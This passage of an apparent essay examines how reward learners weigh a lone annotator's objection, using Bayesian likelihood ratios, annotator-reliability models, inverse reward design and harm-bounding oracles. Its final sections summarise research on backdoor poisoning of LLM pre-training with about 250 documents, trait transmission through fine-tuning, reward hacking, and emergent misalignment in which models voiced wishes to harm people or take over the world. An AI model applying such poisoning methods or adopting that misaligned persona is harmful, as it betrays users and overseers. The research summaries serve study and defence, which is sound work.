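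Multiplying the ratios is valid only if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the instructions contain a misprint that makes every annotator object to a correct dose. Three objections then have a probability of about 0.01 if the objective is right and 0.93 if it is wrong. Their combined ratio is about 93, so the learner still favours the objective by 108 to 1. Even a thousand objections would have a combined ratio below 100, because the possible misprint alone gives them a 1% probability if the objective is right.

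Models that estimate error rates without an answer key usually assume that mistakes are independent. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how these models' estimates change when the errors of medical tests or observers are correlated. The assumption is also doubtful for annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which covers subjective labelling tasks, notes that annotators' decisions are often correlated because they share biases.

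### Learning whom to believe

The 5% was an assumption about all annotators. A learner can instead estimate a separate error rate for each person, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a way of doing this for errors in patient records. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes its use on labels from crowds of workers. The procedure alternates between two estimates:

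1. Guess the right answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's answers with the guesses to estimate how often that person gives each wrong answer.
3. Guess the right answers again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates, and repeat until the estimates settle.

This works well when most people are right most of the time and make unrelated mistakes, but badly for someone who knows more than the others. Suppose 20 annotators check 200 answers about children's medicines. One is a paediatric nurse, who objects to 40 doses that the other 19 consider safe. By the majority's standard she has a false alarm rate of 20%, so the ceiling on her next objection is 5. If she had found 80 faulty doses, the ceiling would be 2.5. Each fault that only she notices makes her next objection weaker. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because the other 19 now have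 even more weight.

Some methods go further and reverse the dissenter's reports. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function from several people's comparisons, along with a trust value α for each person:

P(person prefers the first option) = σ(α × reward margin)

If the learner's trust in a person, α, is zero, it ignores that person's choices. If α is negative, it treats each choice as evidence for the opposite one. In simulations with three reliable people and one who systematically chose the worse option, the average trust was about 0.84 for the three and −0.84 for the fourth. Suppose such a dissenter chooses a critical answer over a flattering one, and the predicted margin for the critical answer is +5 under one candidate objective and −5 under the other. At a trust of −0.84, this choice favours the objective that prefers flattery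 by about 67 to 1.

Reversal is useful if the fourth person really is choosing the worse options. But changing the sign of both the reward function and everyone's trust leaves the probability of every choice the same, so the data can't show which side is wrong. In practice the majority decides, because the method starts with equal trust in everyone and no reward differences, which makes its first step follow the larger group. It found the right direction in all 200 runs when three of the four people were reliable, and in none when only one was. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method for language models, which reverses the training signal from labels it classifies as wrong. A correct objection would be most valuable when the language model starts out badly misaligned, but the paper warns that the method may then put high confidence in incorrect labels.

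Filters that remove unreliable annotators can have a similar effect. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested several on two datasets where the original researchers had identified spammers, people who answer without doing the task properly. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who could be recognised tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators was safest. When more were removed, every method moved the average label further from the honest annotators' average.

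The finding also matters for the ceiling, because the coin-flip model assumes that careless annotators click at random. A developer needs to know how people are careless as well as how often. If the careless 5% always click "harmful", one objection has a ratio of 20. If they always click "safe", they never produce a false objection, and a single objection rules out the objective as long as there are no other mistakes.

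Another approach is to allow for more than one right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a Bayesian model to estimate a separate right answer for each group of annotators. The researchers simulated 150 annotators, about a fifth of them in a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. As those items became more common, Dawid and Skene's model and four other standard methods became worse at recovering the minority's views, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. But a group with 10% of the annotators needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the accuracy that a group with 30% reached with five. A lone objector therefore gains little from this approach. If the nurse were a group of one, the model would have nobody to compare her with and could hardly distinguish her opinions from her mistakes.

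*ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging annotators by whether they agree with themselves. Someone who calls one attack on an ethnic group highly offensive and a harsher attack on the same group inoffensive is probably unreliable, but consistently holding an unusual view is not a sign of unreliability. The nurse would do well on such a test, but many annotators would not.

### Does the annotator have a view to report?

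Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets of feedback on language models for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In one dataset, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in the other, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, apparently because of the wording.

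Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view on the matter, a problem known from opinion surveys since the 1960s. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot, and it may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it. The fourth kind is a genuine preference. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to annotations in general, because all 44 cases involved inconsistent ratings.

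A non-attitude is much like a coin flip, so it lowers the maximum likelihood ratio an objection can have. If 20% of answers were non-attitudes instead of 5%, an objection would have a ratio of 9, and it would take five independent objections to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1. Asking the same annotator again helps only a little. If the original 5% have no view on the question and flip a coin each time, a second objection from her raises the ratio from 39 to 77. She would have to object ten times to overturn those odds, while three different people could do it with one objection each.

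In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators also gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If careless people tend to click "safe", false objections are rarer than a symmetric coin flip would produce, so an objection deserves more weight. But part of the difference in ratings may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the reward models trained on the data.

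They accept that developers could fit a separate noise level for each annotator or item. But they argue that a single scale of noise would treat a person with no view like a person whose view depends on the wording. If the wording stays fixed, only the second person's answers give information about values. Consistency tests also miss an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and so consistently answers a different question from the one the developers meant.

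### What people want and how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot work out both people's wishes and their mistakes from behaviour alone, however much data it has. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

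For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Consider an annotator who always marks overdoses as harmful. At least three explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants children to be safe and judges doses well.
- She wants children to come to harm and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- She wants nothing, and clicks as she does from habit.

More observations can't separate these explanations, because all three predict the same clicks in every case. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is an average over planners:

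P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

Without a prior P(p) over the ways people err, this likelihood is undefined, and so is the likelihood ratio of an objection. An agent that relies on behaviour alone can also do great harm, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only a few instructions, so the explanation in which she wants harm is about as simple as the one in which she wants safety. The explanation from habit is among the simplest. They also conjecture that a realistic account of human biases would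 be long.

The mirror-image explanation raises the same ambiguity that Hosseini and colleagues resolved by trusting the majority. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like that one normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and can't be learned from observation. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and errors, so they must share some of these assumptions. The 5% error rate also depends on one, that a careful annotator's click matches what people want.

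Disagreement between annotators adds another ambiguity. Suppose 80% choose one answer and 20% the other. They may all have the same mild preference and make many mistakes, or a fifth of them may firmly prefer the other answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two answers can't identify the mix of preferences in such a group. Rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

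### Extension, evidence and authority

To measure how often annotators make false reports, a developer needs a standard for what counts as false. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that developers have used three different standards, often without saying which.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers were reluctant to hire candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under the evidence model, annotators supply independent information, either about facts such as a safe dose or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because of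 whom they represent.

The same objection can have a very different force under each:

| Role of the annotator | What makes an objection mistaken | Force of one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | The designers disagree with it | None, once the designers have decided |
| Evidence about a fact | The answer is in fact harmless | Its likelihood ratio |
| Evidence about a community's views | It is not what the annotator thinks | One person in the sample |
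| Authority | It is not what the annotator decided | Whatever the decision rule gives it, such as one vote |

When reports are used as evidence about a community, one objection among n reports should have a weight of 1/n. If 999 people found a joke harmless and the thousandth finds it offensive, a learner that started with a uniform prior over the share of people offended raises its estimate from about 0.1% to 0.2%. Her sincere report is decisive about her own view but hardly changes the estimate of everyone else's.

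Authority works differently because it gives designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. If a panel that represents the public votes that the chatbot should not take sides on a political question, designers have a reason to comply even if they are practically certain that the panel is mistaken. If the panel's rules require unanimity, one member's objection settles the matter, whatever its likelihood ratio. But Coyne says that a panel deciding what is harmful must still reach a reasonable view of harm.

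Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. A group can acquire authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by it. One might object that the designers still choose the panel, write the questions and pay the members. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then submit to their supervision. This reply is fair if the designers don't interfere afterwards. A company that claims to defer to the public but drops annotators who disagree with its staff still makes the decisions itself, while appearing to share responsibility for them.

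One person can still have authority over what is hers. The diner who told the canteen robot to leave her plate alone was giving an instruction about her own plate, not reporting what diners in general prefer. The robot should leave the plate there even if it is certain that she would be happier with the plate gone. The only relevant noise is the chance that she pressed the wrong button.

Coyne recommends considering each quality that developers want in a system separately. Designers may reasonably decide its style themselves, while medical accuracy calls for evidence and political controversies call for authority. The objection to the child's dose concerns medical accuracy, so under this division it counts as evidence, and its effect depends on its likelihood ratio.

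### Is a decisive objection taken up?

Even if that ratio is large enough to overturn the objective, one can still dispute whether the learner has taken up the objection, in Helen Longino's sense of changing in response to criticism, or has just given it a very large weight.

The argument that the learner only counted the objection begins with the arithmetic. A Bayesian learner adds up log-likelihood ratios. The objective began with a lead of ln 10,000, or 9.2, and each objection subtracts ln 39, or 3.7. The developers fixed that 3.7 when they chose the error rate, before any annotator responded. The annotator can't use a click to dispute that rate or to propose an objective that isn't on the list.

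*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related complaint that current training on human preferences settles real conflicts of value "by counting heads", after which developers freeze the reward model and optimise against it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) provides some evidence that dissent disappears in the process. It found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Both criticisms concern averaging and majority votes, and a defender of the counting view would say that a Bayesian learner differs only in using unequal weights.

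The case for uptake is that the weights depend on what the annotator says. Suppose annotators choose from a list of 1,000 comments, including "no fault", and the careless 5% choose at random. The nurse picks "ten times the maximum dose for this age". If the answer has that fault, a careful annotator will pick this comment, so its probability is about 0.95. If the answer is fine, only a careless annotator could have picked it, with probability 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The likelihood ratio is about 19,000, which is enough to overturn odds of 10,000 to 1. A bare click had a ratio of 39 with the same rate of carelessness.

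If she had picked "too cold in tone" instead, the ratio would again have been about 19,000, but in favour of the hypothesis that the tone is wrong, and the odds on the dose would not have changed. Both comments are equally surprising to a learner that trusts its objective, and each changes only the part of the objective that it is about. Uptake requires this sensitivity to content, which a bare click lacks. The calculation assumes that careless people spread their choices evenly. If one annotator in 500 believes a popular myth about this medicine, the ratio for the comment about the dose can be at most about 500.

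Fixing the rules beforehand is also less damaging than it seems. The public standards that Longino requires also exist before any critic speaks. A doctor who knows in advance that a tenfold overdose would be a decisive reason to change a prescription is still listening to the colleague who points one out. A Bayesian learner also doesn't have to fix everything beforehand. It can put a prior on each person's error rate, so that one objection changes how much the next one counts.

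The counting side can answer that the prior on the error rates is fixed as well. But a scientific community also starts from assumptions it hasn't yet examined, so having a fixed prior doesn't alone distinguish a learner from a community. The community's members can criticise its standards, while a learner can revise its error rates only within the model its developers wrote. An objection to that model has to reach the developers.

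So a decisive objection can amount to uptake, but not because it is decisive. A useful test is whether a different complaint from the same person would have changed the objective differently. The comment about the dose passes this test, but the click on "harmful" fails it, even if false clicks are so rare that a single click overturns the objective.

Reasons also let other people check an objection, an advantage that the likelihood ratio leaves out. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people who disagree exchange their justifications as well as their judgements. If the nurse gives the maximum dose and where she found it, the other 19 annotators can look it up and change their own answers, after which it no longer matters how often she makes mistakes.

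## Decisions that one objection reverses while the belief stands

After the diner who had refused to give up her plate objected, the canteen robot still favoured hypothesis A, that diners want only speed, over hypothesis B, that they also want to be asked, by about 212 to 1. Her objection had raised the probability of B from about 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 213. Suppose the next diner also tells the robot to leave her plate. Taking it anyway saves time worth 1 if A is right and does harm worth 1,000 if B is right, while leaving it is worth 0. The expected value of taking the plate is

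before the objection: (21,000 × 1 − 1 × 1,000) / 21,001 ≈ 0.95

after the objection: (212 × 1 − 1 × 1,000) / 213 ≈ −3.7

The robot should now leave the plate, even though it still believes the first diner probably pressed the wrong button. A learner that keeps only its best-fitting objective, as ERM with log loss does, has objective A both before and after the objection, so it still values taking the plate at 1.

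Taking the plate is worthwhile when the odds of A to B exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. The objection lowered the odds from 21,000 to 212, so it reverses the decision for any ratio between those two numbers. The robot would keep taking such plates if the ratio were below 212, and would not have taken them even before the objection if it were above 21,000.

A bank can rationally refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate, as Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In Elkan's example, if the bank approves a transaction, it earns 2% of the amount when the transaction is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. For a $1,000 transaction, the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud exceeds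 3.8%. A warning that raises the chance from 2% to 5% therefore reverses the decision, although the transaction is still 95% likely to be legitimate.

Such a reversal may not last. On ordinary rounds, where the robot doesn't know whether the diner has agreed, each approval still multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.01. About 156 more approvals bring those odds back above 1,000 to 1. The robot would then take plates from diners who refuse, although nobody has answered the complaint.

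### Averaging over objectives or picking one

A robot that maximises expected reward can average each action's reward over hypotheses A and B, weighted by their probabilities, and make this decision from the averages alone. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, note that planning in expectation over many reward functions is equivalent to planning with their mean. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same fact in a proof. Because total reward is a sum, the policy with the lowest expected regret is the best policy for the posterior mean reward. Without further learning, the important difference is between averaging over hypotheses and picking one.

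The robot acts on the averaged reward, so the objection did change the learned objective. The change was specific to the complaint. The value of taking a plate from a diner who refuses fell from 0.95 to −3.7, while on an ordinary round, where 1% of diners haven't agreed, the value of taking the plate fell only from 1.00 to 0.95.

Averaging over hypotheses can lead to a choice that is not best under any of them. Suppose a waiter's demonstrations leave two reward functions equally probable. Under one, the left, middle and right routes are worth 10, 6 and 0, and under the other they are worth 0, 6 and 10. The middle route has the highest mean reward but is best under neither function. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that Choi and Kim object to Ramachandran and Amir's method of returning the posterior mean as the expert's reward, because the best policy for that mean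 may be inconsistent with what the expert did. This is a good objection if the aim is to describe the waiter. For a robot that has to choose a route now, the middle one is sensible, because it earns 6 under both reward functions and either of the others earns 5 on average.

The full posterior becomes useful again when the robot can learn more. Suppose it can ask a manager whether consent matters, which reduces its reward by 0.1, and the answer is always right. Asking has an expected reward of about 212/213 − 0.1, or about 0.9, because the robot will take the plate only if A is right. A robot that has kept only the average of −3.7 has no reason to ask, so it leaves the plate and gets 0.

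Averaging also requires a common unit for the gains and losses under different hypotheses. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes agents that divide their confidence among several ethical theories. Dividing confidence helped curb the extreme behaviour that can come from committing to one theory, but it was difficult to find a principled way to trade off incomparable reward functions. In the canteen, the developer set the loss under B at 1,000. If the error rate is fixed, the button presses are equally probable whether that loss is 10 or 10,000, so no amount of this feedback could correct a bad figure.

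One reply is that the learner can treat the size of the loss as uncertain, starting with a prior over it and updating on feedback that depends on the stakes, such as the choices of a noisily rational person. But if the prior allows enormous losses, expected reward may depend almost entirely on them. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing ten billion is enough to block an action worth 1.

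### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies this kind of uncertainty to a reward function that an engineer has written by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only those terrains and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her function literally may later drive through lava.

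Their method treats the written reward as an observation about what she wants. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the training maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β describes how good she is at designing rewards. To get a probability, the robot has to divide this expression by its sum over all the rewards she could have written. Calculating that sum exactly would require planning a path for each reward, so the researchers approximate it. In one version, the robot acts as if it had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, then applies inverse reinforcement learning.

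The training maps contain no lava, so every training path has the same true value whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The written reward therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two possibilities, and the posterior for lava equals the prior. The literal robot treats the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless, but the other robot doesn't treat it as evidence either way.

Averaging over this posterior wouldn't necessarily keep the robot out of the lava. If a bonus for lava is as likely as an equal penalty under the prior, the mean reward for lava is zero and the robot drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples.

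They tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest tests, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain. In another, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava indicator and saw each square only as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain.

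The cautious robots entered lava on a smaller share of runs than the literal ones, both when the reward omitted lava and when the sensors disagreed. They also avoided it when they had only the 50 numbers. All methods did worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains labelled each square beforehand. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The labels also made it harder for the cautious robots to infer which rewards the engineer might have meant.

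Worst-case planning depends on the reference point from which rewards are measured, but planning by expected reward doesn't. In the canteen, the worst case is −1,000 for taking the plate and 0 for leaving it, so a robot that plans for the worst leaves it. If every reward is instead measured relative to taking the plate, taking it is worth 0 under both hypotheses, and leaving it is worth −1 under A and 1,000 under B. The worst case is now 0 for taking and −1 for leaving, so the robot takes the plate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average behaviour from training worked best in Lavaland, but they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

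"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that its robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as unfamiliar lava, and suggests asking the designer about such cases. The method can't be expected to work well if the prior doesn't include a good approximation to the true reward.

### Consulting the worst plausible hypothesis

Worst-case planning is less extreme when it considers only hypotheses with enough probability. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keeps its most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of the posterior, then maximises its reward in the worst of them. With a share of 99.9%, the canteen robot would consider only A before the objection, because A alone had 99.995% of the probability. After the objection A has 99.5%, so the robot would have to consider B too.

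The table compares four rules for deciding what to do with a plate that a diner has refused to give up. Each cell shows the decision before and after the objection. Leaving the plate has a value of 0.

| Rule | Loss of 10 under B | Loss of 1,000 under B | Loss of 1 million under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting objective only | Take, take | Take, take | Take, take |
| Expected reward | Take, take | Take, leave | Leave, leave |
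| Worst case within 99.9% of the posterior | Take, leave | Take, leave | Take, leave |
| Worst case over every possible hypothesis | Leave, leave | Leave, leave | Leave, leave |

Only expected reward weighs the size of the loss against its probability. Under the 99.9% rule, a loss of a million doesn't affect the decision before the objection, but a loss of 10 is enough to give up the plate afterwards. Under the last rule, an objection can't change the decision, because any hypothesis that isn't impossible can already block the action.

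Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea to put an upper limit on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is true. If the members vote, the majority may outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. But the committee's highest estimate of harm can never be lower than the estimate of the member whose theory is true.

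Theories usually differ in plausibility, so their rule keeps a theory only if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The rule rejects an action if any theory it keeps puts the probability of harm above a chosen limit. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule always keeps the true theory, so the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm.

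In the canteen, A and B each started with a probability of one half. With α at 0.001, the rule drops B before the objection and includes it again afterwards, so one objection can block the action. If B is true, the chance that the rule ever drops it is at most 0.2%.

The guarantee requires that the true theory be on the list and have a prior probability above zero. It doesn't require independent observations. If the observations are independent and the theories are all distinct, a simpler rule works once there is enough data, though the proof doesn't specify how much. This rule uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. If A predicts no harm, that theory is B, however improbable B is. The rule would have blocked the action before anyone objected.

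The researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. With α close to 1, the rule rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the harm estimates over the posterior. Each of the 1,024 possible theories of how the arms paid out had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an α above that value. Even a rule that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

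In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that leaving out a plausible hypothesis is much more dangerous than including a false one. A missing hypothesis can make the system confidently wrong about harm, while a false one only makes it too careful. But Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Caution can also perpetuate itself, because a robot that never takes a doubtful action never learns whether it is safe. Cohen and Hutter's agent can instead let a human mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do better. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

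A harder problem is that the system learns about harm only through reports. As long as the reports are accurate, the theory "this causes harm" and the theory "people report harm from this" make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. Once reporting fails, the data favour the second theory. In the canteen, if the objection button broke, the robot would conclude that diners no longer mind. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a small enough α to keep both theories, so that the system can avoid interfering with reports.

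More recent work relies less on the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals and keeps competing explanations of the data to avoid overconfidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for such a system based on the posterior probability of harm. The safeguard compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold.

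In the canteen example, suppose that leaving the plate carries a one-in-a-million risk of harm from other causes. Taking the plate raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.9 before the objection and 8.5 after it, so a threshold of 5 would allow the action only before the objection. The difference of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of the objection's likelihood ratio, 99.

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a predictor that systematically hides harm. It measures safety against the posterior, so it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise every hazard. The safeguard also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer is risky, as with a medical warning.

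### Small changes in a reward model

In language-model training, a slight change in the reward model can also reverse a decision. A common method samples several answers to a question, then makes answers that score above their average more probable and the rest less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move for an answer to cross the average:

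smallest change = |score − average score| / distance between the answer's features and the average features

If an answer scores 0.02 above average and its features are a distance of 2 from the average, changing the weights by 0.01 in the worst direction lowers its score to the average. One annotator's objection might move the weights slightly further than that and reverse the training on this answer, while leaving most other answers on the same side of the average.

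Ono and colleagues give such fragile answers less weight during training. They consider a separate worst case for each answer instead of being equally pessimistic about all of them. Their method beat ensembles and other cautious methods in most settings when tested on summaries and general instructions.

Pessimism is not always the best response to unreliable scores. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with eight noisy judges. Its method, which spreads behaviour over the plausible reward functions in proportion to their probability, was more robust than pessimistic ensembles. This method would be a poor choice in the canteen, because the robot would still take about 212 of every 213 plates that diners had refused to give up.

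### Costs set in advance

ERM can imitate some of these reversals if the developer weights certain errors more heavily. Suppose the robot has taken 500 plates from diners who hadn't agreed, and one diner objected. Under ordinary 0/1 loss, predicting approval on such rounds causes one error and predicting an objection causes 499, so ERM predicts approval. If the developer weights each missed objection by 1,000, predicting approval gives a total loss of 1,000 and predicting an objection still gives 499, so ERM predicts an objection and the robot leaves the plates. One objection in 500 rounds has then reversed the decision, even though ERM averages over all the rounds and has no posterior.

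Elkan proves a general formula for such weights. If an unneeded precaution has a loss of 1 and a missed harm has a loss of 1,000, the system should take the precaution whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/1,001. A learner that normally takes the precaution above 50% will use this threshold instead if each harmless example counts a thousandth as much or, equivalently, if each harmful one counts 1,000 times as much.

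But Elkan recommends learning the probabilities from unweighted data and applying the costs afterwards. Reweighting the data has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Applying costs at the end also lets them vary from case to case, as they do with the size of a credit card transaction. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) observes that in fields such as health care and criminal justice, people often treat the decision threshold as fixed and known when it is uncertain. If the developer later decides that taking a plate without consent is five times as bad, a system that has kept the probabilities needs only a new threshold, while one with the costs built into its training may need retraining.

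Loss weights also have no effect without examples to apply them to. Lavaland's training maps contain no lava, so even a very large penalty for entering it would add nothing to the average loss. The cautious robot avoids lava without a training example because its prior includes reward functions that penalise entering lava.

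## A few training examples or prompts in a language model

Developers train language models by minimising an average loss, first over billions of words of ordinary text (pre-training) and then over examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). In several experiments, a fixed number of unusual examples had just as much effect when the rest of the data grew, and in one they had more. If the bounded-influence argument described this process well, their effect would have shrunk.

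### Number and share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a small number of documents in the pre-training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They wanted the models to write nonsense after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents this worked about equally well at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents the attempt failed. In fine-tuning experiments, too, success depended on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

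The average loss itself explains part of this. Suppose k documents contain the phrase, and a weight w affects only what the model writes after it. The loss on the other documents doesn't depend on w, so the best value of w is the same however many of them there are.

That argument would apply to a single document too, yet 100 were too few. The reason may be that training stops long before w reaches its best value. A model learns in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of b documents, computes the average slope of the loss over that batch, and moves its weights by that slope times a small number η, the learning rate. In one pass through the data, each document appears in one batch. If each document with the phrase has a slope of about g, all k of them together move w by about

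k × η × g / b

The size of the dataset, n, drops out of the formula because a larger dataset adds training steps without making each step smaller. The formula assumes the simplest kind of training and that the other documents have no effect on w. It still explains why the number of these documents could matter more than their share of the dataset, and why there is a minimum number, because each document changes w only slightly. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of learning steps on such documents.

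The share matters again when the rest of the data affects the same behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models picked up a trait from another model's outputs. When a quarter of the training outputs came from a model without the trait, the trait almost disappeared.

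### When more clean data strengthens an example

In their own experiments, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets a name that has been out of use since the 19th century. When Michael then asked general questions, the model answered like a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users ask the same thing and get modern names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

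In the 600 examples, the name Michael and the question about birds always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. An annotator who prefers an answer that is both shorter and more critical creates the same ambiguity for a reward model. The added examples contain the question without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trained model shows to Michael is

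1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m)]

Here p is the number of examples with the trait, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the others, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent a penalty for departing from the original model. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 examples with the trait transmit about 3% of it on their own. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%. But a single example with the trait transmits less than 0.1%, no matter how much clean data is added.

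The experiments had a threshold too. When the trait was answering in German, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 examples even with 100,000 clean ones, and a smaller model needed a few thousand. Replacing all the matched clean data with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. Clarke and colleagues say that their regression model doesn't explain everything, such as why 50,000 examples were enough for the smaller model with no clean data.

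The same mechanism might help people who object. If all the feedback on a kind of answer consists of objections, a learner may attribute them to the wrong feature. Adding approvals of similar answers that lack the fault would then make the objections more effective, even though each objection would be a smaller share of the feedback.

### What an example implies about the assistant

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The models then began to generate text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world, in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The training examples covered only code but changed the models' behavior well beyond it, so their effect was not just a matter of counting.

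*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict text well, a model in pre-training has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it. Each training example pairs a request with an answer, and is evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who would give that answer. A person who puts security holes into someone's code is more likely than others to wish people harm, so training on such code also makes the Assistant more like that person in other ways.

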